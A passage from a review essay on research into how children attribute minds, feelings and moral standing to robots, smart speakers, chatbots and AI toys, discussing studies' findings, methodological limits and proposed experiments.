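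In the next experiment, 148 children aged five to ten judged all three victims and said whether it was "okay" to treat each one this way. Compared with the boy, the robot was credited with less experience and less agency by older children than by younger ones, and the decline was steeper for experience. Older children were also more willing to say that mistreating the robot was okay. Children's views of what a victim could feel predicted this moral judgment better than their views of what it could do, much as Gray and colleagues found in adults.

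Children can say that a robot matters without giving anything up, so the last experiment used tokens. Each of 151 children aged five to ten received four tokens, which they could give away or keep and exchange for a prize. They made this choice separately for a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. Older children gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock, relative to the boy, than younger children did. But across all ages, the only reliable differences were that the rock received less than the boy and less than the robot. The children chose in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous.

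The decline in moral concern may not depend only on what children think robots can feel. *Becoming speciesist*, by Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, starts from the finding that children prioritise humans over animals less than adults do. If children come to favour humans more strongly as they grow up, their concern for robots would fall along with their concern for monkeys, even if their beliefs about what robots can feel stayed the same.

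### When humanlike robots become creepy

Older children can also react differently from younger ones to a robot they think has a mind. According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, people find very humanlike robots unsettling. In *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman (2019) showed each of 240 participants aged three to eighteen either a machine-like robot or a very humanlike one, and asked how it made them feel and what it could do. Participants older than nine found the humanlike robot creepier than the machine-like one, as adults do, but younger children did not.

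In an article carried by the New Orleans radio station WWNO (2017), two of the researchers explained that younger children preferred a robot if they believed it could think and make decisions. But older children and adults found a robot creepier the more of a mind it seemed to have, particularly a humanlike one, so an adolescent may recoil from a robot because they see a mind in it.

Each participant saw only one of two robots, so the result may partly reflect those particular machines. The evidence from faces is also less clear. *Understanding the Uncanny* notes that a valley appearing before adulthood would support an intrinsic perceptual cause, but describes the evidence for such a valley in infants as methodologically limited. *The uncanny valley effect in typically developing children* reports that typically developing children showed a valley for images of faces, preferring them less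 and then more as they became more realistic, while autistic children showed no such pattern. Perhaps the discomfort has more than one source, and the one involving a robot's mind appears later.

### Neither alive nor not alive

Kahn and colleagues also asked whether Robovie was a living being. Fourteen per cent of the children said yes, 48 per cent said no, and 38 per cent would not choose. One child called Robovie "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues suggest, though they call the idea highly speculative, that these children were putting the robot in a new category. They compare the question to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow.

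The idea fits what Jipson and Gelman found, since neither animals nor ordinary tools have perception and feeling without biology. But talking trains in picture books have feelings and do not grow or breathe, so a child could have met this combination long before meeting a robot. There is also a simpler explanation for the undecided answers, since an adult might call a virus "sort of" alive without having a third category beside living and non-living things.

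Researchers could test the proposal by seeing whether children generalise from one robot to another. People use categories to go beyond what they know, so someone who learns a new fact about one bird will guess that it holds for others. If children have a category for robots, they should extend what they learn about one robot to other robots more than to people, pets or kitchen appliances. It would count against the proposal if children generalised just as readily from a robot to a talking toy, or if they judged each machine separately. The different answers about Nao and Robovie do not settle whether children have such a category, because members of one category can differ a great deal, as dogs and worms do.

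If children chose a familiar category for robots even when they could choose "something else", that would also be evidence against the idea that they see robots as a new kind of thing. Zhang and colleagues asked children which of four cards the robot Naonao most resembled. Among the typically developing children, 40 per cent chose toys, 40 per cent machines, 10 per cent people and 10 per cent animals. No card stood for "something else", so children who saw Naonao as a new kind of thing could not show it. How children sorted the robot was not reliably related to how well they predicted its actions, but twenty children per group are too few to rule out a connection.

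A further test would be whether the undecided answers last. If they come from uncertainty, they should become rarer as children learn how robots work. If children have formed a stable category, they should keep refusing to choose and be able to say what makes robots different.

### Saying yes and playing along

Young children's answers may overstate their belief that robots have minds. They tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions, especially ones they do not fully understand, and they may treat the conversation as a game.

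A tendency to say yes should raise a child's scores for everything. It cannot by itself explain why five-year-olds in Manzi and colleagues' study scored the robots higher than older children did but scored the person lower, by more than half a question in every five. However, a child who sometimes guessed, and said yes more often than no when guessing, would score the person too low and the robot too high. But guessing would not explain why five-year-olds said no to anger, sadness and fear in particular when asked about Nao, so at least some of them were answering the question.

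A bias toward saying yes is more of a concern in Reinecke and colleagues' first experiment. When the researchers counted only yes and no answers, ignoring "how much", children were about equally likely to say that the boy, the robot and the toy bear had been hurt. Some may have agreed because being pushed over sounds as if it hurts. But the children did not say yes to everything, since they credited the bear with much less agency than the robot. The bias is also less of a worry for the older children Kahn and colleagues studied, because four in five contradicted the interviewer's suggestion about a hidden operator.

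Pretence is harder to rule out. Rachel Severson and Stephanie Carlson asked in 2010 whether children treat a robot *as* a social being or only *as if* it were one. The psychologist Herbert Clark had argued in 2008 that people engage with robots much as they engage with characters in a play. A theatregoer can weep for King Lear while knowing that he is fictional.

Kahn and colleagues reply that the children mostly kept to their views through a long interview, even when pressed to explain them, and that the children's behaviour matched their words. Neither point rules out pretence, because children can keep up a game for an hour and act it out. Their third point, which is stronger, comes from Severson's doctoral research. She asked seven- and ten-year-olds about Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and about a stuffed animal, a dog, a tree and a computer. When a child said, for example, that Pleo could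 feel a touch, she asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. Children admitted to pretending about things such as the stuffed animal but not about Pleo. Since they were willing to admit pretence elsewhere, their denial about Pleo is some evidence that they meant what they said.

Severson's youngest participants were seven, however, and the problem is worse at five. Reinecke and colleagues introduced the tokens partly because younger children had attributed a surprising amount of mental life even to the toy bear. They reasoned that a child who was only pretending that a rock mattered would not give up part of a prize for it, but some children did. This could mean that the children really believed rocks mattered, that they wanted to look generous, or that children will keep pretending even when it means giving up a little.

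### Growing older and being born later

All the age comparisons in these studies are cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers compared children of different ages at one time instead of following the same children as they grew. Children of different ages tested in the same year were also born in different years, and no statistical method can separate the effects of age and birth year without further assumptions. Kahn and colleagues held their sessions in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, so their fifteen-year-olds were born around 1992 and their nine-year-olds around 1998. The older group might have doubted Robovie's feelings because they were older, or because they had spent their early childhood among less responsive machines.

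Brink and Wellman (2017) suggest that children who grow up with humanoid robots may never come to find them creepy. If so, the change at age nine may not hold for later generations.

Two findings suggest that age explains at least part of the trend. In Milan, the trend appears among children born only a few years apart. Younger children also attributed more to robots both in Seattle in 2007 and in studies published in 2020 and 2025, so the trend does not depend on one group of birth years. But each study would also show this pattern if every new generation were slightly more willing than the last to attribute minds to machines. In that case, nine-year-olds today should attribute more to robots than nine-year-olds did in 2007. Researchers cannot check this by comparing the existing studies, because the studies used different robots, questions and scoring.

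Following the same children for several years would keep their year of birth fixed, but machines would change as the children grew. Repeating one interview with new nine-year-olds every few years would keep age fixed and show what had changed between generations. Researchers would need to do both, and choose which robot to use. Robovie seemed advanced to a child in 2007, but a child who has grown up with talking devices might find it slow and old-fashioned, and answer differently for that reason alone.

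## What children say about smart speakers and chatbots

The robots that children judged in Milan and Seattle had faces and bodies, so a child who said that Robovie has feelings might have been responding to its eyes, its arms or its words. A smart speaker is usually a plain cylinder that doesn't move, so children who attribute a mind to it must be basing that on its conversation, its human voice, its name or what adults have told them about it.

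### Alexa, Roomba and Nao

Flanagan and colleagues chose three machines that offer different cues. Roomba moves by itself but does not speak, Alexa speaks but does not move, and Nao does both and has a face. The 127 children, aged four to eleven, came from the area around a small city in the northeastern United States. They watched a roughly twenty-second video of each machine, in which Roomba cleaned a carpet, Alexa answered a man's questions, and Nao recited a passage from a film while gesturing. The experimenter then asked whether the machine could think, feel pain, get scared and so on. Children who said yes chose between "a little bit", "a medium amount" and "a lot", so each answer was scored from 0 to 3. On the questions about moral treatment, a higher score meant the child objected more strongly to hitting the machine or yelling at it.

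| Average score from 0 to 3 | Alexa | Nao | Roomba | Change with each year of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.66 | −0.16 |
| Moral treatment | 1.95 | 1.92 | 1.84 | −0.14 |

Children rated Alexa nearly as high for mind as Nao, although Alexa has no face or limbs, and rated both reliably higher than Roomba. The gap between Alexa and Roomba was about as large as the difference in scores between children two and a half years apart in age. For experience, which covered hunger, pain and fear, children rated Nao higher than either household device and did not reliably distinguish Alexa from Roomba. These scores also fell with age, fastest for Nao. Talking seems to have been enough for children to credit a machine with some thought, but they were more willing to credit it with pain or fear if it had a humanlike body.

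This is less certain because children's answers clustered differently for each machine, so each mind score averages a different set of questions. Alexa's included some emotions that Roomba's did not. The children were also more familiar with Alexa, which 82 per cent already knew, compared with 11 per cent for Nao. In the videos, only Alexa answered anyone, while Nao performed a speech. Nao might have scored well above Alexa if it had held a conversation.

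Children also rated each machine from 0 (a lot like a computer) to 5 (a lot like a person). Alexa averaged 1.07, Roomba 0.95 and Nao 2.08, and the ratings did not reliably change with age. So although younger children attributed more of a mind to Alexa than older children did, they did not reliably rate it as more like a person.

The children's comments suggest they objected to mistreatment for different reasons. One ten-year-old said yelling might break the microphone sensors, and another said the robot would feel really sad.

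### Whether a machine can go against its program

Another set of questions tested whether children think machines are free to choose. In one story, someone has programmed a Roomba to clean only the bedroom, and today it is cleaning the bedroom. Children were asked whether it could choose to do something else or had to do this. Between 54 and 58 per cent of children said the machine could choose, depending on which machine the story was about.

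Older children were much less likely to say this, with the odds falling by about 37 per cent for each year of age. Odds are the number who say yes divided by the number who say no, so if a group were evenly split at seven, about 39 per cent would say yes at eight and 20 per cent at ten.

More children thought that a machine could choose not to do harm. When Alexa said something that made a person cry, 79 per cent said that it could have chosen not to, and 74 per cent said that Roomba could have chosen not to hurt someone's toe. In these stories the machine was doing its usual job and nobody had told it to cause the harm, so a child might reasonably think that nothing in its program required it. Some children may also have heard "could it choose not to?" as "should it choose not to?" The higher percentages therefore may not mean that children think machines become freer when someone might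 get hurt.

It is also unclear how well the children understood the word "programmed". When sixteen children seemed confused or asked what it meant, the experimenter told them that someone had made the machine do something. Of these sixteen, 81 per cent said the machine could go against its program, compared with 49 per cent of the other children. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the sixteen may still not have understood the idea.

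### A null result on exposure

Experience with the devices did not clearly explain the decline with age. Older children in the study had encountered more kinds of interactive technology (the correlation with age was 0.33), but exposure had no significant effect in any analysis that also accounted for age.

The study is only weak evidence against a role for experience. A parent or guardian reported which of four kinds of technology, such as home assistants and toy robots, the child had experience of, and the researchers counted these to give a score from 0 to 4. The score didn't measure how often a child used each kind, so a child who talked to Alexa every day could score the same as one who had talked to it twice. Because 87 per cent of the children had at least some exposure, the study also provides little evidence about children with none. As in the research on robots, the effects of age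 can't be separated from those of year of birth.

Some children used their experience to explain their answers. One six-year-old said that Alexa cannot get upset. The child had apparently tested this, and reported that Alexa answered, "I'm not sure about that." Experiments that change what children see or learn are a better test of whether such encounters affect their views.

### When children can answer "maybe"

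In 2021, Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch published a study of children's views of a familiar voice assistant. According to *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (Andries and Robertson, 2023), the children credited it with intelligence and the ability to form friendships, though older children were less inclined to attribute social and emotional qualities to it. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch later found that children also recognise that such devices are not alive and cannot breathe. Jipson and Gelman had earlier found that younger children likewise attributed psychological qualities to a robotic dog while saying it was not alive.

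In 2022, Andries and Robertson surveyed 166 children aged eight to eleven in two Scottish primary schools and interviewed 28 children from a wider age range in small groups. Of the children surveyed, 92 per cent reported having a smart speaker at home. Unlike Flanagan and colleagues, Andries and Robertson let children answer "maybe".

| Question about a smart speaker | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
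| Is it smart? | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Can it make decisions? | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Can it think for itself? | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Does it have feelings? | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Can it feel offended? | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Does it choose to do things? | 13% | 32% | 55% |

Only 1 per cent of the children classed the speaker as human, and 82 per cent classed it as artificial intelligence. But 28 per cent said it has feelings, and more than a third were unsure. If the unsure children had been made to choose yes or no and had split evenly, nearly half of all the children would have said it has feelings. Percentages from yes-or-no interviews may therefore depend a good deal on how unsure children guess.

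Small changes in wording also affected children's answers. A third of the children said a smart speaker can make decisions, but only 13 per cent said it chooses to do things. Perhaps children count picking the right song as a decision, but take choosing to mean that the speaker could have refused. It would be risky to rely on either question alone to measure whether children think a machine has agency.

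The age trend was less regular than in the American study. Forty per cent of eight-year-olds said that smart speakers have no feelings, as did the same share of eleven-year-olds, while nine- and ten-year-olds were most often unsure. Younger children were more likely to think a speaker could be offended, but the oldest were the most likely to call it smart, even though they knew it was sometimes wrong. The youngest children surveyed were eight, so the study may have missed ages at which beliefs about feelings change more.

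In the interviews, younger children often inferred emotions from what a speaker did. Some thought that Alexa sings "Happy Birthday" because it is happy, or goes quiet after someone shouts because it is sulking. Others did not claim to know whether it had feelings, but thought it safer to act as though it did. One girl had concluded from a video about animal emotions that people underestimate them, and she gave smart speakers the benefit of the doubt more because of the possible consequences of being wrong than because of anything the speaker did.

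Over half of the children said it would be unacceptable to throw away a broken speaker, but this was poor evidence of attachment. In the interviews, many explained that throwing devices away is bad for the environment. There were exceptions, including a girl who suggested a gravestone for the speaker in the garden.

How children treat these devices may not match what they say about them. Andries and Robertson describe a 2020 study by Festerling and Siraj of 27 German children aged six to ten. Some said "please" and "thank you" to voice assistants, but more used unfriendly or aggressive language, such as "you stupid thing". The American children had objected to a stranger yelling at Alexa, but children may not apply the same rule to themselves when a speaker annoys them. The German children also saw constant availability as a difference between assistants and people. They thought a person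 has the right to ignore a question but an assistant does not.

### One memory or two

In *Theory of AI Mind*, Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023) tested whether children think about conversational devices as they think about people. They used the fact that two smart speakers can draw on the same account, while two people do not share what they know in this way. An adult who tells one speaker their favourite song may therefore expect the speaker in the next room to know it too.

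In the study's videos, a man called Scotty goes into an office and tells "Paisia" that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". He then goes to the dining room and tells a different Paisia that it is "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". When he returns to the office, he asks the first Paisia to play his favourite song. The two Paisias were women who looked quite different for some participants, and smart speakers with different shapes but the same voice for others. The researchers swapped the songs for some participants, so a general preference for one song could not explain the results.

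The 57 adults mostly expected the first woman to play the first song, since she had not heard Scotty change his mind, but they mostly expected the first smart speaker to play the second song. Owning several connected speakers made no detectable difference to their answers, so adults may have learned how such devices work in other ways.

The 131 children, aged three to eight, did not show this difference. By about five, they expected the first speaker to play the first song, as though each speaker had its own beliefs. When the Paisias were people, children's answers correlated closely with their scores on standard false-belief questions. Dietz and colleagues conclude that children first make sense of conversational devices using what they know about agents.

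But children might reach the same answer from what they know about objects. A shopping list written in one notebook does not appear in another. A child who thinks of a smart speaker as a talking notebook should also expect the first speaker to keep the first song. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could add two notebooks or two simple voice recorders to the experiment and see whether children treat the speakers more like these or more like people.

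The experiment also measures how many separate stores of knowledge people think the speakers have, not how much of a mind they attribute to each one. An adult could believe, without contradiction, that all Alexa speakers share one mind with a rich emotional life. So the difference between adults and children does not show that children attribute more of a mind to the speakers.

Finding no difference also does not show that children think of devices and people in exactly the same way. If the 131 children were spread evenly across six ages and two conditions, each group would have about eleven children, only about four of whom would have more than one smart speaker at home. Dietz and colleagues saw a hint that the oldest children with several speakers were starting to answer as adults did, but they had too few such children to be confident.

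### A chatbot with a red panda's face

Chatbots built on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can follow a child's story and add to it, whereas earlier assistants mostly handled separate requests. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 American children aged five and six to make up stories with Fluffo, a red panda with an animated face, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4. Each child told a story with Fluffo alone, with a parent alone, and finally with both. Only two children had used an AI chatbot before.

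Afterwards the researchers used the Attribution of Mental States questionnaire from the Milan studies. They dropped the questions about desires and intentions because too many answers were missing.

| Average number of "yes" answers out of 5 | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Emotion | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagination | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowledge and thought | 4.44 | 4.85 |

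Children scored their parents reliably higher on all four, but the chatbot's scores were also high, averaging nearly four out of five. Children in Milan had said yes to 2.7 out of every five questions about pictures of humanoid robots. The comparison is flawed because the Italian sample included older children, and none of the Italian children had just made up a story with the robot. Some of the "yes" answers about Fluffo may also have been reasonable descriptions of what it did. Fluffo registered what children said, so a child could agree that it can hear without thinking that it experiences sound.

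During the storytelling, children wore a cap that shone near-infrared light into the head. The amount of light that returns depends on how much oxygen the blood carries, and busier parts of the brain receive more oxygenated blood. The researchers focused mainly on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is often active when people think about what someone else knows or intends.

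When children were alone with Fluffo, those who attributed more perception to it had more activity on the right side of this area (a correlation of 0.68 among 18 children). When a parent was also present, the correlation was negative (−0.66 among 17 children). Kim and colleagues suggest that children who think a chatbot can see and hear work harder to understand its intentions, and that a parent takes over some of this work by explaining what the chatbot can and cannot do.

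These correlations are not fully independent, because the researchers measured activity in each session against the average across all three. A child whose activity was above that average with Fluffo alone had to be below it in at least one other session, so a positive correlation in one session made a negative one elsewhere more likely. The session with both partners also always came last, when the chatbot was no longer new and the children may have been tired. Even without these problems, activity in this area could reflect effort or confusion as well as thoughts about a mind.

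Children who showed more activity when alone with Fluffo also tended to say at the end that they felt more scared. But the average fear rating was only 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, so a few frightened children may account for the correlation, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Most children seem to have enjoyed the chatbot. When asked for their favourite session, eight of nineteen chose Fluffo alone, seven chose Fluffo with a parent, and four chose the parent alone. Neither this choice nor how often children took turns with Fluffo in conversation was reliably related to how much of a mind they attributed to it.

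### Treating a known machine as company

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies, published between 2022 and 2025, of people under eighteen using chatbots built on language models. Eight of the studies included children who knew a chatbot was a machine but still treated it socially. For example, a child might explain that people had programmed the chatbot and then ask for its favourite colour. Jayathilake and Ma call this "dual consciousness" and see it as a willing suspension of disbelief rather than confusion about what is real.

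A child who asks a chatbot its favourite colour may be playing along, as the review suggests. Or the child may think that a programmed machine can have preferences, in which case the question isn't contradictory. The child may also have a fast social response that differs from their considered answer. Or the question might be a test, since a child can learn something about a chatbot by seeing whether it claims to have a favourite colour. The review counts studies, not children, so it doesn't show how common any of these explanations is.

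In twelve of the studies, children explained a chatbot's failures in human terms, such as saying it was tired or scared, as the three-factor theory would predict for an unreliable machine. Ten studies included non-human characters such as an emu, a tree or a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma cite these to argue that conversation alone may be enough for children to anthropomorphise a chatbot. Smart speakers provide better evidence of this, because many of the characters in the review had cartoon faces, moved, or spoke in expressive voices.

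The review also links particular reactions to stages of development, but the evidence for this is thin. For example, it reports deliberate abuse of a chatbot only among adolescents, and that finding comes from a single study. Research on children under six was scarce, and most studies lasted only one or a few sessions, so they could not show how children's views change once a chatbot is familiar.

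### Toys that talk back

Companies now put language models into soft toys so that children can have open-ended conversations with them. In October 2025, researchers gave three such toys, called Grem, Grok and Gabbo, to eight children aged six to eleven who regularly helped design technology at the University of Washington. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the children began by asking the toys for their names, birthdays and favourite numbers, much as they might ask a new classmate. One girl was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to call.

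The children soon started to test the toys. A boy tickled one toy's toes and complained that it did not react. Another child asked increasingly difficult arithmetic questions and cheered when the toy could not answer. The toys often failed to continue a story or to stop talking when told, so children repeated themselves, shook the toy and banged its head. One pair told a toy that it was under arrest. Another pair said that Alexa responds faster and interrupts less than their toy.

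Dangol and colleagues describe this as children first building a social profile of the toy and then exploring its limits. It is hard to tell from such behaviour whether they thought the toy had a mind, because children also bang on televisions that stop working and put dolls in time-out. One boy said that it is "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12", which suggests that a toy's form can make its intelligence seem out of place as well as more believable.

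In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), children imagined AI versions of toys they already knew. Nine of the 71 chosen toys were objects or sensory toys, such as a tennis ball or a toy dumpling. Children mostly imagined agents that would engage with and support people, and they gave them personalities, so even a toy without eyes can become a character. But the children were inventing these toys, and people can give a character feelings without believing that the finished product would have any.

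### From scripted assistants to present chatbots

Flanagan and colleagues were still interviewing children in April 2020, and Andries and Robertson distributed their questionnaires in autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's public release. The smart speakers in these studies could answer questions, play music and tell jokes, but were much less capable of open-ended conversation than current chatbots. Jayathilake and Ma warn that even findings about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may not hold for later models.

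Children credited Alexa with some ability to think although it had no face and did not move. This finding should carry over to chatbots, because they also converse, and do it better. Children would probably attribute at least some mind to a voice that can follow a long story and remember their name. The scores and percentages are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on what children thought the particular devices studied could do.

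The decline with age is harder to predict. It should appear with newer systems too if it comes from general changes in how children think about non-human things, but if it comes from noticing failures, it may weaken or begin later as those failures become rarer. The six-year-old who decided that Alexa cannot get upset relied on a clumsy answer that a current chatbot would probably not give. But a better model does not guarantee a more reliable toy. The toys in Dangol and colleagues' study used language models and still broke down often enough for a child to conclude, "Yeah, this thing does not work."

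Newer systems can also give children more information about the systems themselves. When a boy asked Grok for its birthday, it gave a date in August and suggested a rocket party. Another product might reply that it is a computer program and has no birthday. Children learn a great deal from what others tell them, so two children of the same age could reach different conclusions about chatbots because companies gave the chatbots different characters. To separate the effect of what a system says about itself from the effect of better conversation, researchers could give children older and newer systems with the same voice and vary whether each one says it has feelings.

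## Whether experience and teaching change the judgment

Older children attribute less of a mind to Alexa than younger children do, but not necessarily because they have learned more about it. General mental development or a growing preference for humans could change a child's answers even if the child had never used a talking machine. Flanagan and colleagues found that exposure to such devices did not explain the decline they observed.

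The question is whether people can recalibrate, meaning whether experience or teaching can lastingly change which cues lead them to attribute a mind to a machine, or how much evidence they require. The change need not be an improvement. Someone who chats with a companion app every evening and comes to think it has feelings because it remembers her birthday has recalibrated as much as someone who learns to ignore such cues.

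Researchers can test whether an experience causes a change by assigning it at random. If a coin toss decides which children get a lesson about robots, the two groups should be alike on average in age, temperament and gadgets at home, so a later difference between them comes from the lesson or from chance. Following the same people over time shows whether a change lasts, but not what caused it, because people grow older, companies update their machines, and the questions become familiar. Convincing evidence would combine the two methods and also test people on a machine they had not met during the study, because a child who finds out that one robot is a puppet may have learned nothing about other robots.

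### A robot with a remote control

The experiments closest to this standard change what children believe about who controls a robot. Chernyak and Gary (2016) compared five- and seven-year-olds' views of a robot dog that seemed autonomous and one that was remote-controlled. Flanagan and colleagues report that children attributed more emotion, physical experience and moral concern to the dog that seemed autonomous.

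Somanader, Saylor and Levin (2011), in *Remote control and children's understanding of robots*, ran a similar study with 66 four- and five-year-olds and a silver robot called Sparky, which had eyes and wheels. Every child watched Sparky roll up to a red ball and a green ball and hit each one. For half the children, an experimenter first pressed a red or green button and explained that the button made Sparky hit the ball of that colour. The buttons did nothing, because a second experimenter in the next room drove the robot for both groups. The children then answered fourteen yes-or-no questions about Sparky.

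| Share of "yes" answers about Sparky | No remote control | Remote control |
|---|---|---|
| Can it see you, think, remember you, count to five? | 59% | 40% |
| Does it get hungry, have a mommy, is it alive? | 30% | 23% |
| Does it have wires inside, can it break, and so on? | 61% | 67% |

Only the difference in the top row was reliable. Children who had seen the buttons were less willing to say that Sparky could see or remember, although it had eyes and moved in exactly the same way. So by the age of four or five, whether children attribute a mind depends on what they believe causes the movement as well as on whether the movement is goal-directed.

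The effect may be smaller than the table suggests. Children in the remote-control group also said yes slightly less often about a person and a television combined, so some of the drop may reflect a general change in how readily they said yes. Somanader and colleagues do not report assigning children at random. When asked whether Sparky had moved by itself or something else had moved it, only 18 of the 34 four-year-olds answered correctly, about what guessing would produce.

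Even a large, clean effect would not show that children had changed their standard for attributing minds. A robot that someone steers with buttons gives less evidence of a mind than one that steers itself, so a child who credits it with less memory has responded sensibly to what she was told, using the standard she already had. To find out whether her standard had changed, researchers would need to introduce a second robot with no buttons in sight and test whether she had become more doubtful that it had a mind. Somanader and colleagues suggest that children judge such machines case by case, which gives little reason to expect this change.

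Researchers can also lead children to attribute more mental states to robots. *Children's psychological and moral attributions to a humanoid robot*, a thesis, reports that children attributed more intentions to a robot when it showed stronger cues of autonomy, and that this affected how far they held it morally accountable. *Influence of Animallike Affective Non-verbal Behavior on Children's Perceptions* concerns an animal-shaped robot that might help teach children that animals have minds and emotions. Children ascribed more mental abilities to the robot when it expressed emotion the way an animal does. But children who ascribed more mental abilities to it did not generally object more to cruelty toward it, so teaching children to attribute minds may not increase their moral concern. Using such a robot to teach kindness to animals might also lead children to conclude that robots have feelings.

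### Children with more robots at home

Growing up around robots gives children far more experience of them than a few minutes with a remote control. In her thesis *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life*, which preceded a 2008 article with Kevin Crowley, Bernstein (2006) asked whether children with more experience of robots judged them differently. She tested 60 children aged four to seven at a museum in Pittsburgh. Each child placed pennies on pictures of eight things to show, for example, which could think or needed food. The pictures included a humanoid robot and a rover, a wheeled robot with no human shape.

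Meanwhile a parent filled in a survey about the child's opportunities to learn about robots. A child got a point for each kind of robot-related activity or possession, such as visiting an exhibit, building a robot, or owning robot books or toys. Bernstein classed children with three or more points as having high opportunity.

| Average number of intelligence characteristics, out of 5 | Low opportunity (34 children) | High opportunity (26 children) |
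|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 2.47 | 3.58 |
| Rover | 2.21 | 3.27 |
| Computer | 1.38 | 2.42 |
| Calculator | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| Cat | 3.24 | 3.30 |

The five characteristics were thinking, remembering, planning, learning and adding numbers. Children with more opportunity credited the robots with about one more of these, but not with any more biological characteristics. They rated the cat almost exactly as the other children did, so they probably weren't just putting down more pennies for everything. If experience made the difference, it led these children to attribute more to machines, contrary to the idea that familiarity makes people less impressed.

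Experience may not be the cause, though. The high-opportunity group contained 21 boys and 5 girls, and the low-opportunity group 10 boys and 24 girls, so the comparison is partly between boys and girls. Children who already think robots are clever are also more likely to ask for one as a present. The score also counted books and videos about robots, so some children may have learned less from how robots behave than from what people say about them.

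Bernstein also proposes that experience weakens the link children make between intelligence and life. Among low-opportunity children, those who thought the humanoid robot was alive gave it an average of 3.58 intelligence characteristics, and those who did not gave it 1.86, a reliable difference. Among high-opportunity children, the averages were 4.08 and 3.08, and the difference was not reliable. This does not show that the link was weaker in the high-opportunity group, because that group was smaller and a real difference was more likely to go undetected. When Bernstein tested directly whether the link depended on opportunity, she found no reliable evidence that it did. Her study doesn't establish the proposal, but the idea is still attractive because children with more experience may have learned that a machine, such as a calculator, can be clever without being alive.

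A school course on how AI works avoids one of these problems, since the whole class takes it whether or not they like robots. But a change in scores between the start and end of the course may not all be due to the course. Suppose that a class's average rating of a chatbot's mind falls from 3.0 to 2.0 over a term, while the average in a similar class without the course falls from 3.0 to 2.5. The course then accounts for half a point, and the rest comes from other causes, such as growing older, news stories or answering the same questionnaire twice. Children also know what answer their teacher wants. A pupil can learn to write "it only predicts words" and still apologise to the chatbot, in which case the course has changed her considered answer but not her fast response. A better test would be given months later by someone other than the teacher, using a machine that wasn't discussed in class.

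### Parents and children at a maze

Children learn much of what they know about machines from other people, and their parents are a likely source. Druga, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *How smart are the smart toys?*, recruited 30 children aged four to ten and 23 parents in the Boston area, forming 30 parent-child pairs because some of the children were siblings. Parents and children separately watched videos of a mouse and of Cozmo, a toy robot with an animated face, looking for cheese in a maze. The mouse or robot searched systematically in some videos, wandered in some, and reached the cheese on the first try in others. Participants rated how smart it was in each video, then chose which of the two was smarter.

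Participants also drove Cozmo through a real maze, seeing only what its camera saw. Half did this before giving their ratings and half afterwards, which made it a small experiment on the effect of experience. The order made no difference to the answers. A short drive did not noticeably change how smart people thought the robot was, though an hour of driving might have done more.

In 21 of the 30 pairs, parent and child chose the same one as smarter, and ten pairs explained their choices in very similar language. How strongly the 21 matches suggest a family resemblance depends on how popular each choice was. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, about 15 pairs would have agreed. If four in five people of every age had favoured the same one, two strangers would agree 68 per cent of the time, so about 20 pairs would have matched without any family influence.

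Druga and colleagues also measured how far apart people's ratings were, which allows a better comparison. Overall, children's ratings were no closer to their own parents' than to those of unrelated participants. Only the ratings of the ten children aged eight to ten were reliably closer to their parents'. Druga and colleagues conclude from this that, by the age of eight, children's views of how intelligent these agents are have been strongly influenced by their parents.

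That is a lot to conclude from ten children, and the resemblance could have other sources. Parents and children live with the same robot vacuum cleaner and watch the same films. They also share genes, which may affect how readily they attribute minds. Children may influence their parents too, as often happens with technology, when the child explains a new device. Parents and children also gave different reasons. When describing the robot, 91 per cent of the older children referred to its strategy, compared with 30 per cent of the parents. None of the older children referred to mental abilities such as remembering, but 35 per cent of the parents did. If the children had taken their view of Cozmo from their parents, they would probably have taken some of the reasoning too.

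An experiment could show whether deliberate teaching changes children's judgments by giving randomly chosen parents a particular account of a robot to pass on at home, and then questioning the children. It would not test what children learn in other ways, and a child may learn more from hearing a father thank Alexa than from anything he says about how it works.

### When the novelty wears off

In most of the studies of children and robots, researchers questioned the children once, often within an hour of the first meeting. Kühne, Peter and colleagues, in *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?* (2024), point out that a single measurement may mostly reflect the robot's novelty, and they questioned the same children in six waves. Anthropomorphism peaked after the first interaction, stayed level briefly, and then declined. The children followed two paths, one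 starting with moderate to high anthropomorphism and the other with low to moderate. Those who had previously seen real, non-fictional robots in the media were more likely to be on the higher path.

Kahn and colleagues interviewed children straight after fifteen minutes with Robovie, when their tendency to attribute a mind to it may have been close to its peak. If those children had met Robovie every week for two months, fewer might have said that it had feelings.

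The ratings may have declined because the children raised their standards. Perhaps they noticed that the robot repeated itself and came to need more than a friendly greeting before attributing mental qualities to it. But they might also have been bored with the robot or the questionnaire, and given lower ratings without changing their minds. Testing them with a new robot would help separate these explanations. If anthropomorphism rose sharply again, the children would have learned only about the first robot, not about robots in general.

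The link with media exposure resembles Bernstein's result. In both studies, children who had more exposure to real robots attributed more to the robot in front of them. Neither study assigned exposure at random, which weakens both results.

### Imagining that one has helped

In earlier work by Ward and colleagues, people attributed a greater ability to feel pain to a robot when they read that someone had harmed it. The proposed explanation is that people understand a moral act as something one party does to another who can feel it, so when something seems wrong, they assume there is a victim.

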